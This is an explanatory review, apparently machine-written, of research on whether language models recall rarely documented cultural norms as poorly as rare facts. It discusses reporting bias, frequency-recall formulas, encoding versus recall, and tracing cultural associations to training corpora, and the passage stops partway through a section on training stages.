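# Do language models learn rare moral and cultural norms as poorly as rare facts?

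## What counts as a rare fact and a rare norm

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of text to predict the next word. People use these models as assistants, asking them for facts, such as when somebody was born, and for advice on how to behave. Models generally recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears in their training text. It is less clear whether the same is true of moral and cultural norms. If it is, an assistant will give worse advice to people whose customs are rarely written about.

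### How a model is trained

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the actual next word more probable. This process repeats over trillions of words. Nobody labels sentences as facts or norms, and the model learns both kinds of information about Indonesia, for example, because they help it predict the next word.

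Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, on preferences (judgments by people or other models about which of two answers is better) and on reasoning tasks. These stages shape the tone, caution and default advice that users see.

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Much of post-training fits this definition, but researchers who study culture mostly use the word for an extra round of training with a narrow purpose. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, for example, Ramezani and Xu (2023) fine-tuned English-language models on survey answers about morality to see whether the models would then estimate each country's moral views more accurately.

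### A birth year and a wrapped present

Albert Einstein was born in 1879. This is a plain fact because the question of when he was born has one answer, which anyone can check and which doesn't depend on who asks or where they live.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 9,261 situations built from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of profiles of national customs. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The host should set it aside because, according to the Atlas, Indonesians do not open gifts as soon as they receive them.

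A norm is a rule, shared in a group, about which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) explains that such rules don't have to be written down. Social pressure keeps them in place, and children learn many of them without deliberate teaching.

Unlike the error of dating Einstein's birth to 1878, breaking a norm is a matter of degree. A host who tears the wrapping off a gift at once may be hardly rude, somewhat rude or very rude. The judgment also depends on the situation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) gives the example of laughing, which suits a party but not a funeral. Members of the same group also disagree. When Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked people in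 five countries whether a person should follow a local norm or a personal preference, agreement was lowest among participants judging their own culture. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) treats culture as a distribution of shared meanings, which a test with one correct option per country leaves out.

Norms also differ from values, which are general standards, such as loyalty or equality, by which people judge actions. According to Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, values hold across situations, while norms usually concern particular ones. Knowing a value isn't enough to determine the norm. A host who wants to show respect for the giver could set a gift aside or open it on the spot and admire it. Studies often blur the two. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, state the distinction in a footnote but say they largely ignore it.

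### Three senses of "rare"

A fact is rare if few documents state it, but its rarity doesn't make it any less a fact. Many pages give Einstein's year of birth, while the birth year of a village schoolteacher of his generation may be recorded only in one parish register.

Like a fact, a norm is rare in text when few documents state or imply it. It can also be rare in practice, because the situation it covers seldom arises or few people follow it. Even a norm that many people follow strictly may be rare in text if those people write little online.

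How often a norm applies can easily differ from how often people write about it. Hardly anyone ever has to greet a monarch, yet instructions for doing so are plentiful. Borah and colleagues use a scenario about a private sauna in Finland, which guests should enter without a swimsuit or towel. Finland has fewer than six million people, but they have good internet access, and visitors enjoy writing about saunas. By contrast, the Indonesian rule about presents applies in a country of more than 270 million people, on an occasion that comes up all the time, but Indonesians have little reason to write it down for one another.

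Others may write a great deal about people who publish little themselves. For example, a model that learns about Afghan dress from foreign reporting learns an outsider's account. Ramezani and Xu raise a related worry. English text often mentions political violence together with certain non-English-speaking countries, so a model might wrongly infer that people there find such violence justifiable.

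The phrase "rare in practice" can also mislead, since a strong norm against a behaviour can make it rare. Almost nobody kisses in a job interview, for example, because the norm against it works. The survey behind *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) therefore had participants rate how common a behaviour is separately from how appropriate it is.

### Why the obvious goes unwritten

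Even where people write a lot, their text misrepresents how often things happen. In 2013 Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared word counts from about a trillion words of web text with common knowledge about the world. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by roughly fifteen to one. They called this mismatch reporting bias and attributed it to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and leave out what the listener can be expected to know. People also prefer to write about what is interesting.

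Norms seem especially likely to go unstated in text, because people who share them don't need them explained. An Indonesian novelist, for example, doesn't need to explain why a host puts a present aside unopened. So a norm that everyone in a society follows can still be rare in its writing, and this is true of English-speaking societies too. Such norms are probably spelled out mostly in guides for foreigners. If so, written accounts over-represent the norms that surprise visitors, especially the groups of visitors for whom the most guidebooks are written.

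Unstated rules still leave indirect traces in text. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences that presuppose something ("Both my legs hurt") or report that something expected didn't happen ("I dropped the glass, but it didn't break"). A story in which a guest winces as the host rips open the wrapping paper similarly implies the gift norm.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time filled in some of what people leave unsaid, but overestimated how often rare, newsworthy events such as dying happen, even compared with how often text mentions them. Larger models did better on at least one task. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome certain kinds of reporting bias.

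The evidence from models that combine images and text is less encouraging. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of captions, such as counts, positions and the order of events. More data, bigger models and captions translated from other languages did not by themselves teach models the missing skills, but captions from annotators explicitly told to include these details helped.

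Their explanation for why colour is the easier case is that black shoes and a black horse share a colour, so a model can carry the concept from one to the other, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Whether norms are more like colour or more like "before" is an open question. Respect for a guest might transfer from the dinner table to the birthday party, or it might require different things in each place.

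### Knowing a norm and following it

Norm knowledge is a model's ability to say correctly what a named group approves or disapproves of. Norm adoption means that the model's own judgments or conduct follow the norm, whether or not the model can describe it. For example, a model shows knowledge if it can answer that Indonesians customarily set a gift aside unopened when they receive it. It has not adopted the norm if it helps a user in Jakarta plan a party and suggests a time for unwrapping presents in front of the guests.

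One reason for the split is that an ordinary request seldom mentions the norm, so the model has to identify that a norm is relevant. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) notes that access to cultural knowledge does not determine which norms apply to a scenario. Its example is a request for sunscreen advice, where expectations about appropriate clothing may also apply.

Post-training can also change how often a model follows a norm. Borah and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training, using questions where a local norm conflicted with a personal preference. After training, Meta's Llama chose the preference more often, while the model from the French company Mistral chose the norm more often. The questions stated both options, so the results show a change in the models' behavior but are little evidence of what they knew.

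Arif and colleagues tested models' knowledge of norms and their free-form advice on the same scenarios. With only the country named, three models picked the documented behaviour from two options in 76% to 87% of cases, but their advice matched it in only 58% to 75%. Lucky guesses may explain much of this gap, rather than a failure to use knowledge, because random guessing would score 50% on the two-option test. On the crude assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the two-option scores correspond to knowing about 51% to 75% of the norms, and the gap almost disappears.

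A model can also follow a norm without knowing it. When Arif and colleagues named no country, 40% to 52% of the free answers still matched the norm of the scenario's country. For example, a model that recommends discretion to every host will follow the Indonesian rule by chance.

### Stand-ins for training frequency

To test whether frequency matters, researchers need to know how much text from or about a society a model was trained on. This amount is the society's representation in the training data. Developers often keep their training data private, so most studies use a proxy.

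The most direct proxy is a count of documents in a public corpus. For Einstein, one can search for pages that contain both his name and "1879", but the gift norm has no such fixed wording. Keyword searches can mislead even on simpler matters. In one large collection, 8.8% of the captions contained words for counting, but Kamath and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that only 1.7% involved real counting. A search also misses passages that only imply the norm. A raw count doesn't separate assertions from denials or errors, either. A program that Gordon and Van Durme describe extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the reverse.

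Other researchers use the share of web content in each language as a proxy for rarity. Ramezani and Xu, for example, note that about 7% of the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was not in English. This proxy misses differences between societies that share a language. Algerians and Saudis gave different answers to the same Arabic questionnaire on everyday norms. The proxy also misses what people write about a society in other languages, such as the Cultural Atlas entry on Indonesian presents, which is in English.

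The number of speakers is easier to look up, but it is a less direct measure of how much text is available for training. A small society with universal schooling and cheap internet access may publish more than a far larger one whose languages are mainly spoken rather than written.

National income and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, are available for nearly every country. They can serve as proxies for internet access and publishing, but they also correlate with other differences between countries. One is atypicality, or how far a society's pattern of norms lies from the average pattern of other societies. Eriksson and colleagues report that more developed societies tend to be less atypical. A model that had no information about individual countries and always guessed the world average for each behaviour would therefore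 appear more accurate for rich countries. Its guesses would be fairly accurate overall because, according to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, ratings vary much more between behaviours within a society than between societies for the same behaviour.

### The human yardsticks

Researchers also need human answers to compare with a model's. Four sources recur, all of which usually treat a country as a single culture:

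- **World Values Survey:** people in dozens of countries report their values and attitudes, including whether acts such as divorce are "never" or "always" justifiable.
- **Hofstede's questionnaire:** the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used it to score countries on broad dimensions such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power.
- **Moral Machine data:** visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.
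- **Global Study of Everyday Norms:** 25,422 people in 90 societies, many of them students, rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of 10 situations.

Only the last of these measures everyday norms in the strict sense, as graded judgments of particular acts in particular places.

There are three competing explanations for how well models do on such measures. The first is that models learn norms the same way they learn facts, so they learn poorly whatever their training text rarely mentions. The second is that models infer rare norms from common ones, so they need few examples of any particular norm. The third is that models have learned more norms than their answers show, but fail to recall or apply them.

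## How frequency governs the recall of facts

Language models learn facts through repetition. Each passage in pretraining adjusts the parameters only slightly, but a fact that appears in many passages gets many adjustments in the same direction. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a rare fact gets few adjustments, and later training on more common material often overwrites them.

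### Counting the documents behind a fact

Much of the later work starts from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), in which Kandpal, Deng and colleagues asked whether a model answers a question more reliably when more of its training documents support the answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A plain text search would miss pages that call the poet Alighieri, so they used entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to an entry in a database. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the public training corpora of the GPT-Neo and BLOOM model families.

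Accuracy rose with the number of supporting documents for every model tested. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents supported the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Each tenfold increase in documents therefore added roughly ten percentage points on average.

Models do poorly on questions about rare facts because they haven't memorized the facts, not because the questions are harder. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents. Models also did well on rare questions when Kandpal and colleagues gave them the paragraph containing the answer.

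To show that supporting documents cause the higher accuracy, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a corpus of English web pages, then trained a second model on the same corpus with some documents removed. They took 100 questions from each tenfold band of frequency and deleted every document that supported any of the answers, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on well-documented questions but hardly changed on rare ones, because the original model had already failed most of those. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, so part of the fall may be because it was slightly worse overall.

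In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by swapping documents instead of deleting them. They used OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They started from a version saved shortly before the model learned certain facts, substituted unrelated documents for those that mention both halves of each fact, and ran that stretch of training again. Accuracy on those facts fell, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. Moving such documents earlier in training made the model learn the facts sooner.

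Even without the documents, though, accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. It fell to that level only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half of the fact. Explicit statements of a fact therefore help a model learn it, but the model had evidently also learned some of the links from earlier training text or from documents that connect the two halves indirectly.

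The counts are also rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting invented facts into the training text of small models a known number of times. Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so this relationship doesn't depend on the flawed counts.

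*LMEnt* (2025) presents evidence that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and that the point in training at which a fact first appears may also matter. Frequency in pretraining also affects what a model can learn afterwards. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on updated documents. The models learned new facts about frequently mentioned entities, at least for a while, but almost none about rarely mentioned ones.

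Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. For questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size. They extended that line to human accuracy and estimated more than a quintillion parameters (10¹⁸), although their introduction gives the figure as one quadrillion (10¹⁵). The largest model with a published parameter count in the studies below has 1.6 trillion parameters, so even the lower figure is about 600 times as large.

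### One formula for frequency and size

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined frequency and model size in a single equation. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". Software checked the references against publication databases. The quality score, between 0 and 1, combines how well the bibliographic details match a real publication with how relevant that publication is to the topic. The software agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time. Smith co-founded the company behind the software, but the co-authors ran this comparison.

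The equation is:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

- P is the number of parameters in the model, in billions.
- S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of publications.
- α = 1.48 is the weight of model size.
- β = 0.46 is the weight of topic frequency.
- γ = −5.19 is a constant that sets the overall level.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It turns zero into 0.5.

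The numbers come from 16 of the models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and use every parameter for each word.

Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they measured frequency by counting scholarly works instead of training documents. They acknowledge that a topic with more publications offers more correct answers as well as getting more mentions. Any ten of the 1.2 million works on climate change would be correct, whereas the catalogue lists only 32 on preventing rural school dropout. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may therefore come from the larger number of correct answers.

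Another of their results is less open to this objection. Larger models recall papers that other authors mention less often. The real papers that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion.

The equation comes from treating recall as picking out a signal from noise. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading out one concept therefore also picks up traces of others, which are the noise. In a space with N dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model has less noise. The signal grows with the number of times the training text mentions the concept. A model recalls the concept if the signal exceeds the noise, so the signal multiplied by √N must be large enough.

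If the signal grows as a power of frequency, and N as a power of the parameter count, then taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum, with one term for frequency and one for size, as in the equation. Smith and colleagues could not check these assumptions separately, and they chose the S-shaped curve because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1. The theory therefore makes the formula plausible but does not prove it.

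For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 220,000 works, the sum in brackets is 1.48 × 1.85 + 0.46 × 5.34 − 5.19, or almost zero, so the predicted quality is 0.50. Ten times as many works would add 0.46 to the sum and raise quality to 0.61, while ten times as many parameters would add 1.48 and raise it to 0.81. The topic would need about 1,600 times as many works to match the larger model through frequency alone.

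The same tenfold increase in the number of works raises quality much less at either end of the curve. It would raise a quality of 0.90 only to 0.93. A model with 1 billion parameters scores about 0.01 on a topic with 32 works and would score only 0.02 with 320.

At the low end, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, models fill in templates instead of recalling anything. The smallest Llama gave nine references on political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years. A small Qwen model, from Alibaba, gave a first author the surname Smith in all 24 topics. This fits a finding in *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) that models with little information favour the words most common in their training text.

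On the ramp, the steep middle of the curve, quality rises steadily with the logarithm of size or frequency. Models there often cite a real paper but get the year or a co-author wrong. At the ceiling, adding text or parameters makes little difference. Several leading closed models levelled off between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85, so the ceiling may be higher than their scores suggested.

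The equation gives the following scores for a topic with a million works and one with a thousand. The last row is for a size well beyond those used to fit the equation.

| Parameters | Million works | Thousand works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 400 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

Small models fail on both a common topic and a rare one, so the gap between them is small. The gap widens as larger models begin to master the common topic and narrows once they learn the rare one too.

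Model size alone accounts for 42.1% of the variation in quality across the 16 models and 24 topics, and topic frequency accounts for a further 17.8%, leaving about 40% unexplained. Some of the remainder must come from how developers train their models, since a Llama and a Qwen with 8 billion parameters each scored 0.32 and 0.05, respectively. Quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the full set of 38 models, with a median correlation of 0.55. These results cover only one kind of fact, in English.

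Across all 24 topics, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores and topic frequency was only 0.02. The model scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention, a gap that overstates how much frequency affected its scores overall. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their rounded coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion. A very large model can apparently lose most of its dependence on frequency and still do badly on a very rare topic.

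### Stored but out of reach

Kandpal et al. and Smith et al. both scored the answers that models gave. A wrong answer may mean either that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates these two failures. It calls storing a fact "encoding" and producing it when asked "recall."

Their test uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each question q, a model answers eight times, and its grade is

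g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones.

To test encoding, the researchers show the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the word just before the answer. In one task the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question placed at the end. The fact counts as encoded if the model's grade exceeds 0.5 on either task. To test knowledge, they ask four questions without the passage. Two ask where Oasis first played, in different wordings, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact counts as known only if the model's grade exceeds 0.5 on all four.

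Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer without reasoning first. The older view that models lack most rare facts still holds for small models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying the two rates shows that it could directly recall about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60%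 would have risen only to about 63%, so nearly all of the 24-point gap comes from differences in recall.

Frequency still affects encoding, however. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 0.5% of popular facts and 5.5% of rare ones, an elevenfold difference, while recall failures were only 2.4 times as common for rare facts. So few encoding failures remain that they add little to the total number of failures.

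Part of the gap between encoding and recall also comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. The passages, which average 116 words, may also contain clues, although the researchers tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess from them. These problems matter less when comparing popular and rare facts, because both groups went through the same tests.

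A model can store a fact and still be unable to produce it, as *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows. The researchers taught two copies of a small model the capitals of invented countries, using identical sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Beforehand, one copy had seen other capitals in five formats, including questions and instructions, while the other had seen them only as plain statements. Both copies could complete the original sentences almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy gave the right answer for 97.7% of the countries and the second for none.

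Training the second copy four times as long on the same sentences did not help. Practice with other facts did, even when the answers in that practice were wrong or concerned currencies instead of capitals. A model can therefore learn how to respond to a type of request from one set of facts and apply it to another. Repeating a fact in the same form may not be enough to make it usable.

Reasoning before answering also helps models recall facts they have stored. In Calderon and colleagues' test, reasoning models used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Recall improved most for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which cut the gap from 21 points to 12.5.

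Reasoning helps with these questions even though they need no chain of deductions. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found the same effect on simple questions and attributed part of it to the model retrieving related facts on the way to the answer. If the model makes up one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Rarer than Wikipedia

A fact with its own sentence in Wikipedia is not very rare in training data, because developers often include Wikipedia several times and other sites copy it. A finding that models encode nearly all such facts is therefore weak evidence that they encode a custom described only in a regional newspaper.

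*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested rarer facts, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and 201 models. A tenfold increase in parameters raised overall accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. In the rarest tier, where about half of the questions concern little-cited computer scientists, the best models answered only 22% to 28% correctly. Reasoning helped most in the middle tiers and not at all in the rarest one, as one would expect if the models had never encoded those facts.

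The scores in that tier are low partly because of the method. Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them, and the rarest tier contains those that even the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could not answer. Lucky guesses, on the other hand, raise the scores.

Facts on which sources disagree pose a different difficulty, because models often fail to give both accounts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,094 such facts, collected from web pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The three best of 32 models failed outright on only 2% to 3% of the questions, but even the best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on just 52.4%.

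The number of documents supporting the more common account mainly predicted whether models recalled anything correct, while the number supporting the less common account predicted whether they gave both accounts. These correlations use counts from a public corpus, not from the models' own training data.

Reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but slightly lowered it for two of the smallest models. In some cases, a model concluded while reasoning that one account was the consensus and dropped the other. So a model that omits an account may have judged it to be wrong rather than forgotten it. Norms are more like these disputed dates than like Dante's birthplace, because members of a group often disagree about them. A model could report what most Indonesians think about opening presents and leave out the view of a sizeable minority.

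### What the rule predicts for norms

Badhe and colleagues count cultural knowledge as part of the long tail, along with rare languages, specialist fields, and very old or very recent events. If norms belong in the long tail, they should show the same patterns as facts.

Norm knowledge should rise in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text about a society. With Smith and colleagues' coefficients, twice as much text would raise a score of 0.50 to just 0.53, while a thousand times as much would raise it to 0.80. Those coefficients come from scholarly references, and nobody has shown that they hold for norms, so the prediction covers the shape of the curve but not its exact slope. Because the expected gains are logarithmic, a fair test has to compare societies for which the amount of text differs by large factors. Equal knowledge of these societies' norms would be evidence against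 the rule, unless the scores were all near the minimum or maximum.

The gap between well-documented and poorly documented societies should be smaller in the largest models than in mid-sized ones. It may well grow between small and mid-sized models, as in the table above, because small models recall little about any society. A widening gap in a study of only small models could therefore still be consistent with the rule. A gap as wide in the largest models as in mid-sized ones would be harder to reconcile with it.

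Reasoning should also improve norm knowledge, most of all for rarely documented norms that the model has encoded. If it brings no improvement for the least documented societies, the model may never have encoded their norms. An improvement would be harder to interpret for norms than for facts, because a model might infer a norm it has never encoded. It might work out how Indonesians treat a wrapped present from what it has learned about their neighbours, but it cannot work out where Oasis first played if it never encoded that fact.

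## The view that norms follow the same rule as facts

A language model learns norms from text, as it does facts. A child in Jakarta can learn from an aunt's frown not to open a present right away, but a model can learn from the frown only if somebody wrote about it. The simplest expectation is therefore that models learn norms, like facts, poorly when few documents state or imply them.

### Why norms might be even harder to learn

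A model that has learned general principles still needs text about specific norms, because much of what norms require is arbitrary. A model that has learned what respect is still has to learn whether Indonesians open presents in front of the giver, much as it has to learn that Dante came from Florence rather than Siena.

Rare norms may also conflict with more of the training text than rare facts do. Many English stories show someone unwrapping a present while the giver watches, so a model advising the host in Jakarta has to know the Indonesian rule well enough to depart from that pattern. Text about other poets doesn't contradict Dante's birth in Florence. Reporting bias may also make a society's norms rarer in text than the amount the society publishes would suggest.

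Some evidence on culture fits this view. Badhe and colleagues cite CPopQA, a test in which models ranked U.S. holidays accurately but did much worse on important events in regions with less presence online, such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. The test doesn't examine the models' training text, so something other than a shortage of text about those regions could explain the gap. A few studies avoid this problem by searching the training corpora.

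### Tracing dishes and garments to documents

Li, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, examined how a model learns to connect cultures with foods and clothes. They used OLMo-7B, which is an older relative of OLMo 2 and was trained on a searchable corpus, Dolma. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, then did the same for clothing. A second model listed the foods and garments in the completions.

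Their method, MEMOED, then decides whether the model memorised the link between a culture and an item, such as Malaysia and the rice dish nasi lemak:

1. It finds the documents that mention both and measures how far each document is about Malaysia, using log₂(mentions of Malaysia ÷ mentions of all other cultures). The result is zero if Malaysia gets as many mentions as all other cultures combined.
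2. A document counts as contributing if this number is zero or more and the two names appear within 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the longest stretch of text that OLMo-7B processes at once. If the number lies between −1 and 0, the names must be within two sentences of each other.
3. The contribution score is the number of contributing documents divided by the number of documents that mention nasi lemak at all.
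4. The method compares this score across all the cultures for which the model produced nasi lemak. The link counts as memorised if Malaysia's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If the model produced the dish for five cultures or fewer, the culture with the highest score gets the credit, provided that its score exceeds 1/110.

For example, a document that mentions Malaysia four times and other countries twice scores 1, so it counts if nasi lemak appears almost anywhere in it. If it mentions other countries six times, the score is −0.58, and it counts only if the dish appears close to Malaysia's name. With ten mentions of other countries, the score is −1.32, and the document doesn't count.

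The more documents mentioned a culture, the more items the model had memorised for it. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would mean that both counts put the cultures in the same order. The model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. About 42% of its food answers for Mexico were memorised items, compared with none for Trinidad. A check on a later version of OLMo-7B gave consistent results.

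Where the model had memorised little, it often gave items common everywhere, such as chicken, rice and jeans. These generic items made up 4% of the distinct foods but 79% of the food answers, and 11% of the distinct garments but 91% of the clothing answers. Nearly all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised ones. The model also assigned the specialities of well-documented cultures to others, for instance by naming kimonos as South Korean clothing. The more documents on food or clothing a culture had, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

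One would expect this pattern if cultural associations follow the same rule as facts, but the method itself produces some of it. When several cultures share a dish, MEMOED tends to attribute it to the one with the most documents. It classifies biryani as memorised for India and treats its appearance in answers about Pakistan as borrowed, although biryani is also common in Pakistan. The threshold also prevents the method from ever classifying an item as memorised if the model produced it for six or seven cultures, because in a set of seven numbers, none can be more than about 2.45 standard deviations above the average.

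The results also cover only what the model produced unprompted. A model that never mentions a Trinidadian dish in 300 completions might still recognise it by name, just as the models that Calderon and colleagues tested had encoded many facts they couldn't recall. Li and colleagues compared MEMOED's classifications with the judgments of people born in eight of the cultures, who said whether each item was typical of theirs. Agreement was good for clothing and moderate for food (F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.67, where 1 is perfect). But the eight cultures included American, Chinese, Indian and Japanese culture, so the comparison is weak evidence about the least documented ones.

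### What crosses from one language to another

A society's norms may be rare in English text but common in text in its own language. How much that helps an English-speaking user depends on how well models transfer knowledge between languages. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025) measured this transfer in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, using models whose training text they controlled completely.

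They first trained a small, half-billion-parameter model on English Wikipedia after removing every non-Latin character. They then continued the pretraining separately in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan and Mongolian, using text without Latin characters. One version of this training placed some sentences next to their English translations, while the other presented the same sentences and translations as unconnected documents. Both versions contain the same text, so any advantage of the first should come from knowledge crossing between the languages.

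The test had 276 to 598 fill-in questions about each of four groups: Koreans in South Korea, Han Chinese, and Tibetans and Mongols in China. The questions about the groups in China came from a Chinese reference book on the history and customs of the country's ethnic groups. For Korean and Chinese, the paired sentences improved answers both in that language and in English. For Tibetan and Mongolian, they clearly improved answers in English but made little difference in Tibetan or Mongolian.

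Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that knowledge transfers more easily from a language in which it appears more often. To test this, they retrieved the 50 most relevant documents for each question and had a larger model judge whether each document contained the answer. The table shows how often the average item appeared per ten million documents.

| Culture | English corpus | Corpus in the group's own language | Ratio |
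|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Han Chinese | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Tibetans | 1.5 | 91.9 | 62 |
| Mongols in China | 1.6 | 37.2 | 24 |

The results for individual items also fit the explanation. Items that transferred out of English appeared in an average of 9.0 English documents, compared with 4.2 for all items. Items that transferred into English appeared in an average of 4.7 documents in the other language, compared with 2.2 for all items.

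The figures for individual items are better evidence, because the comparison between groups has another plausible explanation. Tibetan text is so much denser in knowledge about Tibetans than English text is that a model trained on it may have little left to learn from English. English text is also only about half as dense in knowledge about Tibetans as about Koreans, a small difference to explain such different results. Still, the experiment shows that a model can use what it learned from Tibetan text to answer questions in English. Counting only English documents would therefore underestimate how much a multilingual model could know about Tibetan customs.

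### How much culture each stage of training contains

The studies so far concern pretraining. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, compared it with later stages by having a language model label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. The labels recorded whether a sample had cultural content, of what kind, and which place it concerned. The team works at the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. These are the results for one widely used dataset from each stage:

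| Stage | Dataset | Samples labelled | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Instructions | Dolci Instruct | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| Preferences (alignment) | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

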